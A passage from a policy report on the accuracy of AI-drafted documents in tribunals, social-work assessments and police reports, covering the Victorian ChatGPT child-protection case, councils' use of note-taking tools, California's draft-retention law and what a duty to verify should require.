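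However, tribunals have to deal with the errors. The Upper Tribunal's judges described searching for a nonexistent case as a "fool's errand" that takes time from other people's cases. Canada's board tells parties that longer submissions are not better. Padding hurts claimants too, because an official reading thirty pages of generic argument is more likely to miss the one paragraph about the beating.

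The Upper Tribunal has reached a reasonable compromise by making lawyers answer for the law and people without lawyers answer for the facts they know. But an unrepresented applicant can still file invented cases without certifying anything about them. Tribunals could ask these applicants to attach a copy of each decision they cite, or a link to it on a free official website. This would require no legal judgment and would expose most invented cases before a judge has to look for them.

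People without lawyers need different help with checking facts. The Civil Justice Council's working group has called for urgent consideration of guidance for them, but the Council advises on the civil courts, so tribunals and benefits offices would have to adopt that guidance or write their own. Useful guidance would tell claimants to list the important facts in their own words before opening a chatbot, including dates they are unsure of and how often each symptom occurs, and then to check that the draft includes each one. If claimants also submitted the list, an official could notice a fact missing from the draft even if the claimant had not.

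## Social-work assessments and court reports

The people described in a social-work assessment usually see it only once it is finished, and the social worker may be the only person at the agency who heard what they said. By contrast, a claimant who drafts her own appeal can check the draft against her own memory.

UK councils have quickly adopted AI note-takers for this work. Magic Notes, made by Beam, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and a list of suggested actions. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, 85 councils use it. Some social workers had already turned to AI themselves. Stephenson and Samuel report in *AI in social work* that 21% of the 713 social workers polled in October 2024 had used it.

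### From the visit to the decision

A typical assessment passes through six steps before a court rules on it or a council's funding panel decides whether to pay for care.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | The social worker doesn't ask, or the family says less because of the recorder | The family |
| Recording and transcript | The tool mishears a name or drops a "not" | The social worker and the family, from memory or the audio |
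| AI summary | The tool invents, leaves out or softens something | The social worker, if she compares it with the transcript |
| Assessment | The social worker combines several summaries and older records, errors included | The social worker; a teacher or nurse, for facts they supplied |
| Manager's approval | The manager reads only the finished text | The manager, for contradictions and stock phrases |
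| Court or funding panel | The decision-maker relies on the text | In court, the parents, their lawyers and any guardian for the child; at a panel, often nobody |

Recording a conversation can affect the evidence even before transcription begins. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*, a webinar run by a Scottish centre for children's care, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that some children were uncomfortable with a recording device because of bad experiences in police interviews. He added that transcription can work less well for people with unfamiliar accents or speech impediments, and for those whose first language isn't English. Assessments of these families are therefore more likely to start from a faulty transcript, and some families will also find the assessment harder to dispute.

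Fewer people can catch an error in the summary than at any other step. Once the social worker pastes the summary into the agency's case system, it becomes the record. A colleague who takes over the case a year later will read "sometimes uneasy with her father's tone" as something the child's previous social worker observed. If the colleague repeats it in a new assessment, checking the statement against the case file won't reveal the error, because the file contains the summary.

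In English care proceedings, in which a council asks the court for a care order, the court normally appoints a children's guardian, a social worker independent of the council who represents the child's interests. The guardian is a strong safeguard at this last step because section 42 of the Children Act 1989 gives them the right to examine and copy the council's records about the child, so they can compare a report with the notes behind it. Courts appoint a guardian in only a minority of disputes between parents about where a child lives or how much time the child spends with each of them.

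### The Victorian doll case

The best-documented failure of this process happened in Victoria, Australia. In December 2023 the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing told the information commissioner, OVIC, that a child-protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) explains what went wrong.

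Child Protection had received information that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The report nevertheless presented the doll as a notable strength of the parents' efforts to support the child's development, calling it one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. OVIC concluded that using ChatGPT had played down the harm to the child and could have affected decisions about the child's care. It did not change the decisions of Child Protection or the court.

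This was reframing, which neither of the usual checks would easily have found. The sentence passes a literal support check because a doll is an age-appropriate toy for a young child. It might also pass a quick coverage check because an earlier part of the report mentioned how the father had used the doll, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The add-back test works better because once the checker puts both facts about the doll in one sentence, it can no longer count in the parents' favour.

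The same news report quotes the department's view that the "overly positive wording" minimised the risk. The department also objected to the phrase "alleged misconduct" for sexually deviant and violent behaviour. If nobody had yet proved the charges, "alleged" was fair and the problem was "misconduct", which can also describe rudeness to a colleague.

Nobody has established why the model wrote the passage. These reports have to assess the parents' capacity to keep the child safe and support the child's development, and the model may have used the toy in the case details to supply material on development. If so, a model given a heading or instruction to describe strengths will describe some even in a case with few to report.

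The report contradicted itself, so a manager or judge who read all of it carefully could have found the problem without the case file. If the report had mentioned the doll only as a toy, they would have needed the case file to notice anything wrong.

### What the regulator ordered

The case was probably not isolated. The department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. Nearly 900 of its employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. These visits don't show that anyone used ChatGPT for casework, and the signs found in the review don't prove that anyone used it for drafting. In the state's parliament, an opposition member pointed out that investigators had found it hard to tell AI text from the unit's existing poor practice.

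OVIC found serious breaches of two privacy principles. One requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information "accurate, complete and up to date". The other requires them to protect that information, which the worker had failed to do by entering details about the family into ChatGPT. The department cited its general policies and online training, but OVIC found that none of them covered generative AI.

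The department later issued guidance on AI, which OVIC thought broadly sound but insufficient, because managers could not see what staff typed into these tools. In September 2024 it ordered six actions:

1. Tell child-protection staff not to use external AI text tools for their work, by 24 September 2024.
2. Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026.
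3. Scan regularly for similar tools over the same period, so that it could block them too.
4. Keep child-protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, also until 5 November 2026.
5. Notify OVIC as it put each measure in place.
6. Report on how well the measures worked every six months from March 2025 to September 2026.

The department accepted the findings and promised to comply. It also argued that OVIC had not found that any staff used generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had made that finding, on the balance of probabilities, about the court report.

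In October 2024 the children's minister, Lizzie Blandthorn, told the upper house that the department was carrying out the actions, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024). Asked whether it had identified every child-protection document that staff might have drafted with AI, she repeated the department's assurances about OVIC's requirements but did not guarantee that it had. She did not say whether anyone had compared the reports in the 100 suspect cases with their files.

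A block suits the privacy breach because it stops most staff from sending a family's details to an outside company, but it does less for accuracy. A worker can still open ChatGPT on her own phone, and none of the six actions requires anyone to compare a report with the case file. The notice also covers only outside tools and Copilot, so it would not stop the department from installing a secure note-taker that describes the doll in the same way. It requires the blocks only until 5 November 2026 but sets no end date for the direction to staff.

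### Errors and checking in British councils

British councils have mostly allowed these tools and made the social worker responsible for the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied how this works in its February 2026 report *Scribe and prejudice?*. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult-care law.

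Many interviewees were enthusiastic about the tools. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes now and then. Several could finish work on time for the first time in years. Social workers also found it easier to listen when they weren't typing.

They had also seen serious errors. One AI draft stated that a client had suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned, but the social worker caught the error before it reached the case file. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes another social worker who had seen wrong names on a child's file and an irrelevant passage about someone's cat. Bruff described drafts in which remarks about the weather or a pet obscured important information, such as a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One social worker called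 the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Most of these errors are visible in the draft. A social worker who reads a false statement that her client is suicidal will notice it because she remembers the conversation. The interviews were much less likely to reveal omissions, since people can only report the errors they notice. In *Scribe and prejudice*, an article about the study, Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, warns that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries may be harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. Rickman's comparison of care summaries for men and women shows how such a bias can arise from omission alone.

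Some people checked each document line by line and saved no time, while others read it quickly for glaring errors and pasted it into the system, which took about two minutes. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 500 words in that time, or roughly a page. An hour's conversation at 150 words a minute produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes 36 minutes to read. Someone who spends two minutes checking a summary is therefore relying on her memory of the visit, which may be good enough the same afternoon but won't be after ten more visits.

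No interviewee believed that errors were getting through in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Those colleagues presumably felt just as confident, so a social worker's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked enough.

The institute found that social workers take full responsibility for the tools' output, according to *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Probation Institute's summary for probation staff. They could face professional or legal consequences for errors introduced by the software. Bruff asked whether some of that responsibility should lie elsewhere in the system, including with the companies that build the models.

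The social worker should answer for any error she could have found by comparing a summary with the conversation it records. But she can't detect a bias that shows only across many assessments. The council and the vendor hold the data from those assessments, so they should have the duty to look for such bias.

### What the councils measured

The Ada Lovelace researchers also found that councils mostly evaluate these tools by how much time they save. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's description of current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". Some councils did evaluate the tools thoroughly, but many could not afford to.

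Stephen Morgan, service director for social work at Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that before the council introduced Magic Notes, its children's social workers were working nine hours a week more than their paid hours and spending a third of their time on administration. In a pilot with the adult-protection team, the tool saved "up to nine hours a week on average", which mixes a maximum with an average and leaves the typical saving unclear. The council then trained 1,100 staff, of whom about 300 use the tool regularly. It plans to measure how staff spend their time after a full year, which will be more informative than the pilot because it can be compared with the earlier figures.

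Morgan called Magic Notes "a Dictaphone and a typist" and said that the council doesn't ask it to analyse data. This describes the transcript well, but Magic Notes also writes summaries and suggests actions, which, unlike typing, means choosing what matters in a conversation.

Beam commissioned Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov to evaluate its tool. Practitioners reported spending less time on records and assessments, but also described inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct. Because Beam had an interest in good results, the complaints are more credible than the praise.

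A full check would use up much of the time saved. Parker estimates that social workers spend about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, or 7.4 hours of a 37-hour week. Reading transcripts of all those conversations would take about four and a half hours, half of even the largest saving reported in Dumfries and Galloway. Social workers would still save time, as long as their employers don't fill it with extra work. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether the tool would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. Morgan said his council had ruled out using the savings to increase caseloads.

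### The carers' experiment

The public's trust in AI note-taking tools depends heavily on whether the social worker checks the summary. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, published by Meers, Leishman and colleagues in February 2026, reports an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England each read one of three randomly assigned accounts of a social-care needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool recorded and summarised the meeting, and the social worker then checked the summary. The third was the same as the second but didn't mention a check.

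Carers then rated the process on questions such as whether the person could express themselves, whether the council had enough information for a fair decision, and whether the process was transparent and impartial. When the text didn't mention a check, ratings fell sharply on almost every question. With a check, the AI tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the council had enough information, but lower on privacy and on whether the council treated the person as an individual.

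In their comments, most carers cautiously supported the tools if a person checked the output and if carers could properly consent. Some were enthusiastic, and others saw the tools as a necessary evil. A minority, many of them older, opposed any use of AI in social care.

The experiment measured opinions about an imaginary assessment, and carers on a paid survey panel may differ from families facing a court case. It still shows that a single mention of checking makes people much more willing to accept AI notes. But the carers could not tell whether "checked" meant two minutes or two hours. A council that tells families a social worker checks every summary will gain their trust however brief the check is, so it should also tell them what the social worker compares the summary with.

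### Checking duties in professional codes and agency policies

Several codes and policies already regulate social-work records, though most predate AI or refer only loosely to checking.

Social Work England, the profession's regulator, adopted professional standards in 2019 that require records to be "clear, accurate, legible and up to date" and to document how the social worker reached their decisions. The British Association of Social Workers, a membership body, tells social workers in its code of ethics to keep clear, impartial and accurate records, include only relevant matters and specify the source of their information. Under the Department for Education's statutory guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, assessments of children in England should identify risks, build on strengths, include the child's voice and be open to challenge.

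Dumfries and Galloway's AI rules require staff to edit every note, take ownership of it and copy it into the case system themselves. Managers then check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as if AI wrote them.

| Text | Accuracy | Missing facts | Slanted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Work England's standards | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| British Association of Social Workers' code | Required | Not mentioned | Covered by "impartial" |
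| *Working Together* | Not its focus | Partly: risks and the child's voice must appear | Partly: both strengths and risks must appear |
| Dumfries and Galloway's rules | Social worker must edit every note | Not mentioned | Partly: records must be personal to the family |
| Victoria's privacy principle | Reasonable steps required | Covered by "complete" | Covered in practice, since OVIC treated the doll passage as inaccurate |

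The British Association of Social Workers' rule on sources may be the most useful of these for AI drafts, though it wasn't written for them. A social worker who has to note where each statement came from must go back to her notes or the transcript and read the original words. This makes her more likely to notice a statement that is softer than its source, though she could still miss a fact the draft omits.

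Dumfries and Galloway's check on style could make bad reports harder to detect. A record should describe a particular family, and a manager who looks for stock phrases may find passages that nobody edited. But if the manager asks only for more natural wording and doesn't check the content, the report could stop sounding like AI and still contain its errors. OVIC relied partly on odd language and sentence structure to establish that the Victorian worker had used ChatGPT.

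Bruff reported that some councils ban AI transcription in statutory work, which includes formal child-protection duties, while others encourage it. Some police forces ban it in meetings with social workers and children because they doubt its accuracy. A social worker at a joint meeting may have to follow the stricter rule, even if her own council allows transcription.

Social Work England has been studying AI but has not yet settled how detailed its rules should be. Its research, described in *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, found that generative AI is the most common kind in social work. An evidence review for the regulator, *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, raised the question of who is responsible for decisions that AI systems make. The regulator also commissioned Research in Practice's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial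 intelligence (AI) in social work*, which examines how prepared the workforce is and what AI implies for the professional standards.

The regulator's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes discussions in which some participants worried that prescriptive rules might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own practice. The worry has some merit, because a social worker with a checklist may stop thinking once she has ticked every box. But a standard would leave judgments about the family to her and settle only what she has to compare with what before she makes them. Without one, colleagues in similar jobs are spending anywhere from two minutes to several hours on the same task.

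American social workers have asked for clearer guidance. In a University of Texas survey by the Moritz Center (2026), respondents considered AI very useful for documentation, but many said they had too little training and were unsure which uses were appropriate.

### Laws that already demand completeness

Social workers and their agencies already have legal duties to include certain things, and these duties apply whether or not AI wrote the draft.

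**Realistic options in adoption cases.** In *Re B-S* (2013), the Court of Appeal in England dismissed a mother's appeal in an adoption case but criticised the "sloppy practice" of councils, guardians and some judges. It held that when a council asks a court to approve adoption without the parents' consent, its evidence must address every realistic option and analyse the arguments for and against each. The options might include a return home with support, placement with a relative, long-term fostering and adoption. In *Re R* (2014), the same court explained that this did not require anyone to examine unrealistic options.

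*Re B-S* in effect requires a check that the assessment covers every realistic option. A judge can spot a missing option without seeing any notes, because the options are much the same in most cases. But the check can fail if a fact is missing. Suppose an aunt tells the social worker, "I'd take him tomorrow if the council could find me a second bedroom." If the AI summary records only that the aunt has no room, placement with her no longer looks realistic. The assessment then analyses the remaining options thoroughly and appears to meet the standard.

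**Openness in care proceedings.** In *R v Hampshire County Council, ex parte K* (1990), the High Court held that councils must openly disclose relevant material about the child that might help parents answer the allegations against them. This duty covers the underlying records as well as the report, so the parents' lawyer can ask for the visit notes, though this helps only if someone kept them.

Under section 12 of the Care Act 2014, an English council must give an adult a written record of their needs assessment. The adult can also have it sent to a carer or anyone else they choose. The assessment must cover how the adult's needs affect their well-being and what they want to achieve in daily life.

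The adult can check the copy for errors but may not recognise the ones that matter. To qualify for support, an adult must have needs that arise from an impairment or illness, be unable to achieve at least two of a list of everyday outcomes, and suffer a significant effect on their well-being as a result. Under the regulations, someone counts as unable to do a task if doing it alone causes them significant pain or takes them much longer than would normally be expected.

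Suppose a man with arthritis can't wash without help, which counts as one of the two outcomes he needs to be eligible. He tells the social worker, "I can get dressed, but it takes me an hour and my shoulder's agony by the end." The AI summary says that he dresses independently. If dressing would have been his second outcome, he loses his eligibility because of that summary. He may well agree with the summary when his copy arrives, since he does dress himself. Councils could make the right to a copy much more effective by sending the eligibility test with the copy. The Act also sets no deadline for the copy, so it may arrive after the funding panel has decided.

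UK data-protection law lets people ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data and to fill gaps in it, for example by adding a statement of their own. Few other rules treat a gap in a record as a defect in itself. But the person has to find the gap, and correcting the record does not by itself reopen a decision.

US dependency courts decide whether to remove children from their parents. Parents and children can sue social workers who mislead these courts, under a federal law that allows claims against officials for violating constitutional rights. In *David v. Kaulukukui* (2022), the Ninth Circuit said a claimant must allege a deliberate or reckless misrepresentation or omission that was material to the judge's decision. California law also removes immunity from social workers who maliciously fail to disclose evidence they know would help the parents.

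Lawsuits against social workers who mislead courts can succeed. In 2007 a jury awarded Deanna Fogarty-Hardwick $4.9 million against Orange County, California, after social workers misled the court that took her daughters away. One daughter later brought her own claim, and in *Hardwick v. County of Orange* (2017), about 17 years after the removal, the Ninth Circuit refused to grant the social workers immunity.

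An omission by an AI tool would rarely meet this test. A social worker who trusted a summary and didn't notice the gap was careless at most, unless she filed the tool's drafts knowing that it regularly dropped important facts. As with search warrants, the missing fact must also have been decisive.

### The example report inside an agency

Suppose the social worker who signs the example report works for an English council and has an hour before the report is due.

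If she spends two minutes on it, she will probably find nothing except perhaps the unfamiliar study. Her manager reads the report next. It doesn't contradict itself, unlike the Victorian report, which had a visible contradiction about the doll. The manager might ask for a copy of the study, but has no reason to question the attendance figure, the father's absences or the child's unease. A manager who followed Dumfries and Galloway's rules would also ask whether the report sounds personal to this family, and it does.

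Social Work England's standard on accuracy should lead her to check her notes, delete the study and change 7 appointments to 11. Whether she replaced "uneasy" with "scared" would depend on how strictly she interprets accuracy. She could leave out the reason for the father's absences and still meet the standard's wording, because he did miss two sessions.

The British Association of Social Workers' code would help the social worker more if she followed its advice on sources. To cite a source for the father's absences, she would have to find the line in her notes, which in this case also says that the centre was closed. Looking for a source for the child's feelings, she would find the words "I'm scared when Dad shouts". But if she had recorded the closure in her notes of a different visit, she could cite the absences correctly and still miss the reason for them. To find it, she would need to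 read all her notes with the court's decision in mind.

*Working Together* would direct the social worker to the child's voice, as would the Children Act, which requires the court to consider the child's wishes and feelings and any harm the child has suffered or is at risk of suffering. "Scared" is relevant to both, while "sometimes uneasy" gives the judge little reason to ask about harm.

The father can ask the council to add to its record that the centre was closed, and the mother can have the attendance figure corrected. Their lawyers can also ask for the notes.

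The child has the least chance of anyone in the report of correcting it. She probably won't read it. Only her mother has a reason to ask for the notes that record the girl's fear, and only if the girl has also told her about it at home. Because this is a dispute about time with a parent, the court may not have appointed a guardian who could read what she said in the council's file.

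## Keeping source notes, recordings and first drafts

Anyone can search for the invented study in the example report and find that it doesn't exist, even years later. But proving that "uneasy" understates the child's fear requires the visit notes, so it can't be done if the council destroys them. Most omissions can also be detected only by checking the source record.

Rules on keeping these records are most developed for American police reports, partly because body cameras already record many of the events. Supporters of a California bill told legislators that prosecutors rely "virtually 100 per cent" on police reports when they file cases, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Fradella and White note in *AI is writing police reports* (2026) that nearly all convictions follow guilty pleas, so a court may never compare the report with the footage.

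### Police reports and body-camera footage

Hundreds of American police departments use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and writes a narrative from the transcript. It does not process the video, so it will miss a bruise that nobody mentions. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection.

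Some errors are obvious, while others are plausible enough to go unnoticed. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) reports that a tool in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Fradella and White describe an Australian test of Draft One on a past case, in which the draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that", but a prosecutor who read only the draft would have had no reason to doubt it.

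Supervisors don't reliably screen out weaker AI-assisted reports. In a 2026 experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones AI had helped to write. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, but approved the same share of both kinds, about 22%. They did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. The evidence on accuracy is modest (p = 0.038), and overall quality scores did not differ. The ratings are also opinions rather than counts of errors found by checking the reports against the footage.

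Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes settings that encourage officers to read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of trained squirrels, that the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Deleting or moving words counts towards the total, so an officer could meet the target by cutting a paragraph, creating an omission. Placeholders that prompt the officer for missing information are more useful, but they depend on the software detecting the gap.

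Neither setting requires an officer to compare the draft with the footage. Unless the agency changes the default, officers in new user roles in Axon's evidence system can generate drafts from transcripts but cannot play the recordings. They can check a draft only against the transcript and their memory.

### Why first drafts disappeared

EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not save its first drafts, which were lost once the officer copied the text into another system and closed the window. An Axon manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. The audit log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not whether the officer or the software wrote each sentence.

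Axon defended Draft One by saying that it followed the long-standing police practice of saving only the final report, according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. An officer who uses a word processor does not keep every draft either. This argument is fair for the officer's own edits but weaker for text the software wrote, because no witness can explain the wording.

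The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, saw AI-assisted police reports as a danger to the officers themselves. In September 2024 it told police that it would not accept narratives produced with AI help. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes this as the first such public refusal by an American prosecutor's office. In the memo, which GeekWire published, chief deputy Daniel Clark described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

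Clark worried that an officer could testify at trial that a report is accurate, then blame the AI when the defence proves it wrong, with no draft to confirm that explanation. Prosecutors have to tell defence lawyers about evidence that an officer has been dishonest, so an honest oversight could damage the officer's credibility in later cases. Clark also complained that Axon did not track its error rate or how many errors officers corrected.

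A ban is difficult to enforce without records. After a complaint in August 2024, a Seattle police sergeant admitted using AI on internal reports, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) asked the city's IT department to look for visits to AI websites. The department found none on eight of the computers the sergeant had used and had trouble connecting to three others. Without the admission, investigators would have had little evidence that the sergeant had used AI.

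### California's law and Utah's

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, as KVPR (2025) reports. The law, now California's *Penal Code section 13663*, applies when police use AI to write all or part of an official report:

1. The report must name each AI program and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
2. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
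3. The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the report.
4. For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so it is harder for a defence lawyer to treat a sentence the officer deleted as the officer's own earlier account.

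An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, according to the California Legislature. Keeping only the first is a reasonable compromise, because comparing it with the final report shows the officer's overall changes. A more serious weakness is that this section requires the audit trail to identify the footage but does not require the agency to keep it. Under another California law, Penal Code section 832.18, agencies are to consider keeping footage of arrests and uses of force for at least two years and other footage for at least 60 days, so a report can be kept longer than the footage it is based on.

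The law defines AI as systems that draft from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into a chatbot.

Axon responded to such laws by scheduling a December 2025 release of a setting that keeps original drafts. The setting is off by default and available only to American agencies. The system does not save edited versions or the details that an officer types or dictates before generating the draft. If the draft contains a threat that is not in the footage, a reader can find out that the officer added details but not whether the threat was among them. Agencies can also have drafts deleted along with the footage, though Axon advises against this if they must keep reports longer.

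The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI content, and the author must certify that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy. It does not require anyone to keep a draft. In January 2026 the law's sponsor introduced *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which would make agencies publish their AI settings, including whether they require a minimum amount of editing. That would let the public judge an agency's safeguards, but the bill as introduced had no rule on drafts. According to SmarterArticles, no Wyoming law specifically requires police to keep the AI draft or to disclose that AI helped write the report.

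### What each record can prove

If the council in the example report kept the visit notes, the first AI draft and the instruction given to the tool, each would help answer a different question.

| What the reader compares | What the reader could find | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with signed report | "Scared" has become "uneasy", and the closed centre is missing | The report misleads the court |
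| Notes with first draft | The draft already has "uneasy" | The tool softened the quotation, and the social worker missed it |
| First draft with signed report | The draft has "scared", but the report has "uneasy" | The social worker softened it |
| Instruction with first draft | Someone asked for a positive tone | The instruction probably caused the change |

The first draft alone would not show that the centre was closed if the tool had left that out. California's law is therefore more useful for determining who made an error than for finding the error. An agency that can keep only one record should keep the source material.

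Keeping both the first drafts and the footage would also make it possible to look for patterns across many cases. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that companies selling police both AI drafting and other equipment have an interest in how reports describe that equipment. He presents this as a risk, not as something a company has done. Testing for it would require comparing many drafts with the footage, for example in cases where an officer fired a Taser.

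British prosecutors have a different reason to keep drafts. They must give the defence a schedule of unused material, which lists relevant items the prosecution holds but does not rely on. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* argues that if AI invents evidence in a draft witness statement, the draft belongs on that schedule even if someone corrected the error before the witness signed. The same reasoning should apply to a draft that left out something the witness said.

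### Prompts and interview records in court cases

Some American judges require lawyers to keep records of their AI use. In the Northern District of California, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang's standing order of July 2023 requires records showing which parts of a filing AI drafted. It also suggests keeping all prompts sent to outside AI tools, mainly to show that lawyers protected confidential information. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, in the same district, makes lawyers responsible for keeping all their prompts in case they become relevant. Readers can sometimes tell from a prompt why a draft is slanted, as they could from the officer's request in *Gibson*, but they can't learn from it what the client said.

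The Civil Justice Council observed in its interim report that AI-prepared witness statements could mislead unless lawyers have to keep notes or audio of the interview, but it proposed no duty to keep them. Under Practice Direction 57AC, a statement drafted by a lawyer should not go beyond the record of the interview. That restricts additions, but it would not stop a lawyer from leaving out the driver's phone.

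### Privilege

The work-product objection to disclosure rules also applies to stored prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright suit by authors, Judge Martínez-Olguín held that the prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT were opinion work product, which American courts protect especially strongly.

People who use a chatbot without a lawyer's involvement have less certain protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product covered documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude on his own initiative. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's use of ChatGPT, and *Morgan* later took a similar approach. These results can be reconciled because Heppner had lawyers who had not asked him to use the tool,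 whereas a person without a lawyer prepares her own case.

These decisions affect who may see a prompt but don't settle whether someone should keep it. A judge can inspect a disputed record privately, and the author can use the record to answer an accusation. But people without lawyers need a warning before a court tells them to keep their chats, because an opponent may ask for the chats and *Warner* does not bind other judges.

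Privilege is a much weaker objection for police reports and social-work assessments, since officers and social workers write them as part of their ordinary duties. In *Re L* (1996), the House of Lords held that litigation privilege does not protect expert reports in care proceedings, because the child's welfare matters more there than the contest between the parties.

### Privacy, cost and reluctance to be recorded

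A recording of a home visit may include a sister's medical condition, a neighbour's name and an hour of talk unrelated to the case. Under UK data-protection law, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose, but the law sets no fixed period, so each council has to choose one. Deleting the audio once a social worker approves the summary protects the family from a leak, but it also destroys the best evidence of any errors in the summary. If one purpose of the recording is to let people challenge the assessment, the council can justify keeping it until they have had a fair chance to do so.

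Keeping recordings also exposes them to the software company. California bars vendors from selling or sharing police data except for the police agency's purposes or under a court order, but lets them access it for "system refinement", among other things. Agencies that buy note-takers for child-protection work should negotiate a narrower exception.

Text and speech cost little to store. A 600-word draft takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them fit in less than half a gigabyte. An hour of compressed speech takes up roughly 14 megabytes, so a social worker who records 7.4 hours of conversation a week for 46 weeks would produce about 5 gigabytes a year. Video files are much larger, though police already store them for other reasons. Staff time costs more than storage, because someone has to find the recording, remove other people's details and hand it over. Axon's "disclosure headaches"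 are real, but they come from giving defendants evidence that may help them.

Reluctance to speak while being recorded is harder to solve, because no retention rule can recover what a frightened child or parent never said. Agencies should let people refuse recording without disadvantage and accept careful notes instead. If the notes quote people exactly, a reader can still use them to spot a quotation that the draft has softened, but not to find what the social worker failed to write down.

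### A minimum record for each document

The record should be as small as possible while still allowing someone to do a coverage check later.

| Document | Minimum record | What a later reader could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading | The client's account or interview notes, and the first AI draft | Whether the client mentioned a missing fact |
| Brief | The decisions cited, and the research prompts | Whether the lawyer asked only for favourable cases |
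| Witness statement | The interview recording or full notes, any AI summary and the first draft | Whether the driver mentioned his phone, and at which step it disappeared |
| Expert report | Interview notes, prompts, AI summaries and a list of sources read in full | Whether the opinion rests on a study or on a summary of it |
| Benefits claim or appeal | The claimant's own notes, and the agency's interview record and any AI summary | Whether the claimant raised a fact before the agency refused the claim |
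| Social-work assessment | Dated visit notes or a recording, and the unedited AI summary | What the child said, and who changed it |
| Police report | The footage, the details the officer added and the first AI draft | Whether a threat came from the witness, the officer or the software |

Privilege will often keep the other side from seeing the notes, recordings and first drafts behind pleadings, briefs and witness statements, so their readers will mainly be the lawyer and sometimes a judge. A welfare claimant should not lose a benefit because she kept no notes. The agency can store its own records more easily than she can, and it should bear the consequences if they are missing.

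The signer's organisation should keep these records at least until the time for an appeal or complaint has passed. That may be too short for records about children, because English councils must keep the case record of a child in their care until 75 years after the child's birth. If a council deletes the audio after a month, an inaccurate summary could remain the only account of the conversation for the rest of that person's life. The council could keep just the few passages that bear on the decision, in the child's own words, and so store far less private information than the full recording contains.

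## What a duty to verify should require

Saved notes and recordings let someone prove, perhaps years later, that a report left something out. A duty to verify should require the signer to find the omission before anyone acts on the report. Most current rules require only "review" of AI text, but experiments suggest that even careful readers miss much of what is wrong with a draft.

### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

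Biro and others (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review the messages. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and roughly the same share of the omissions, so most errors of both kinds would have reached the patient.

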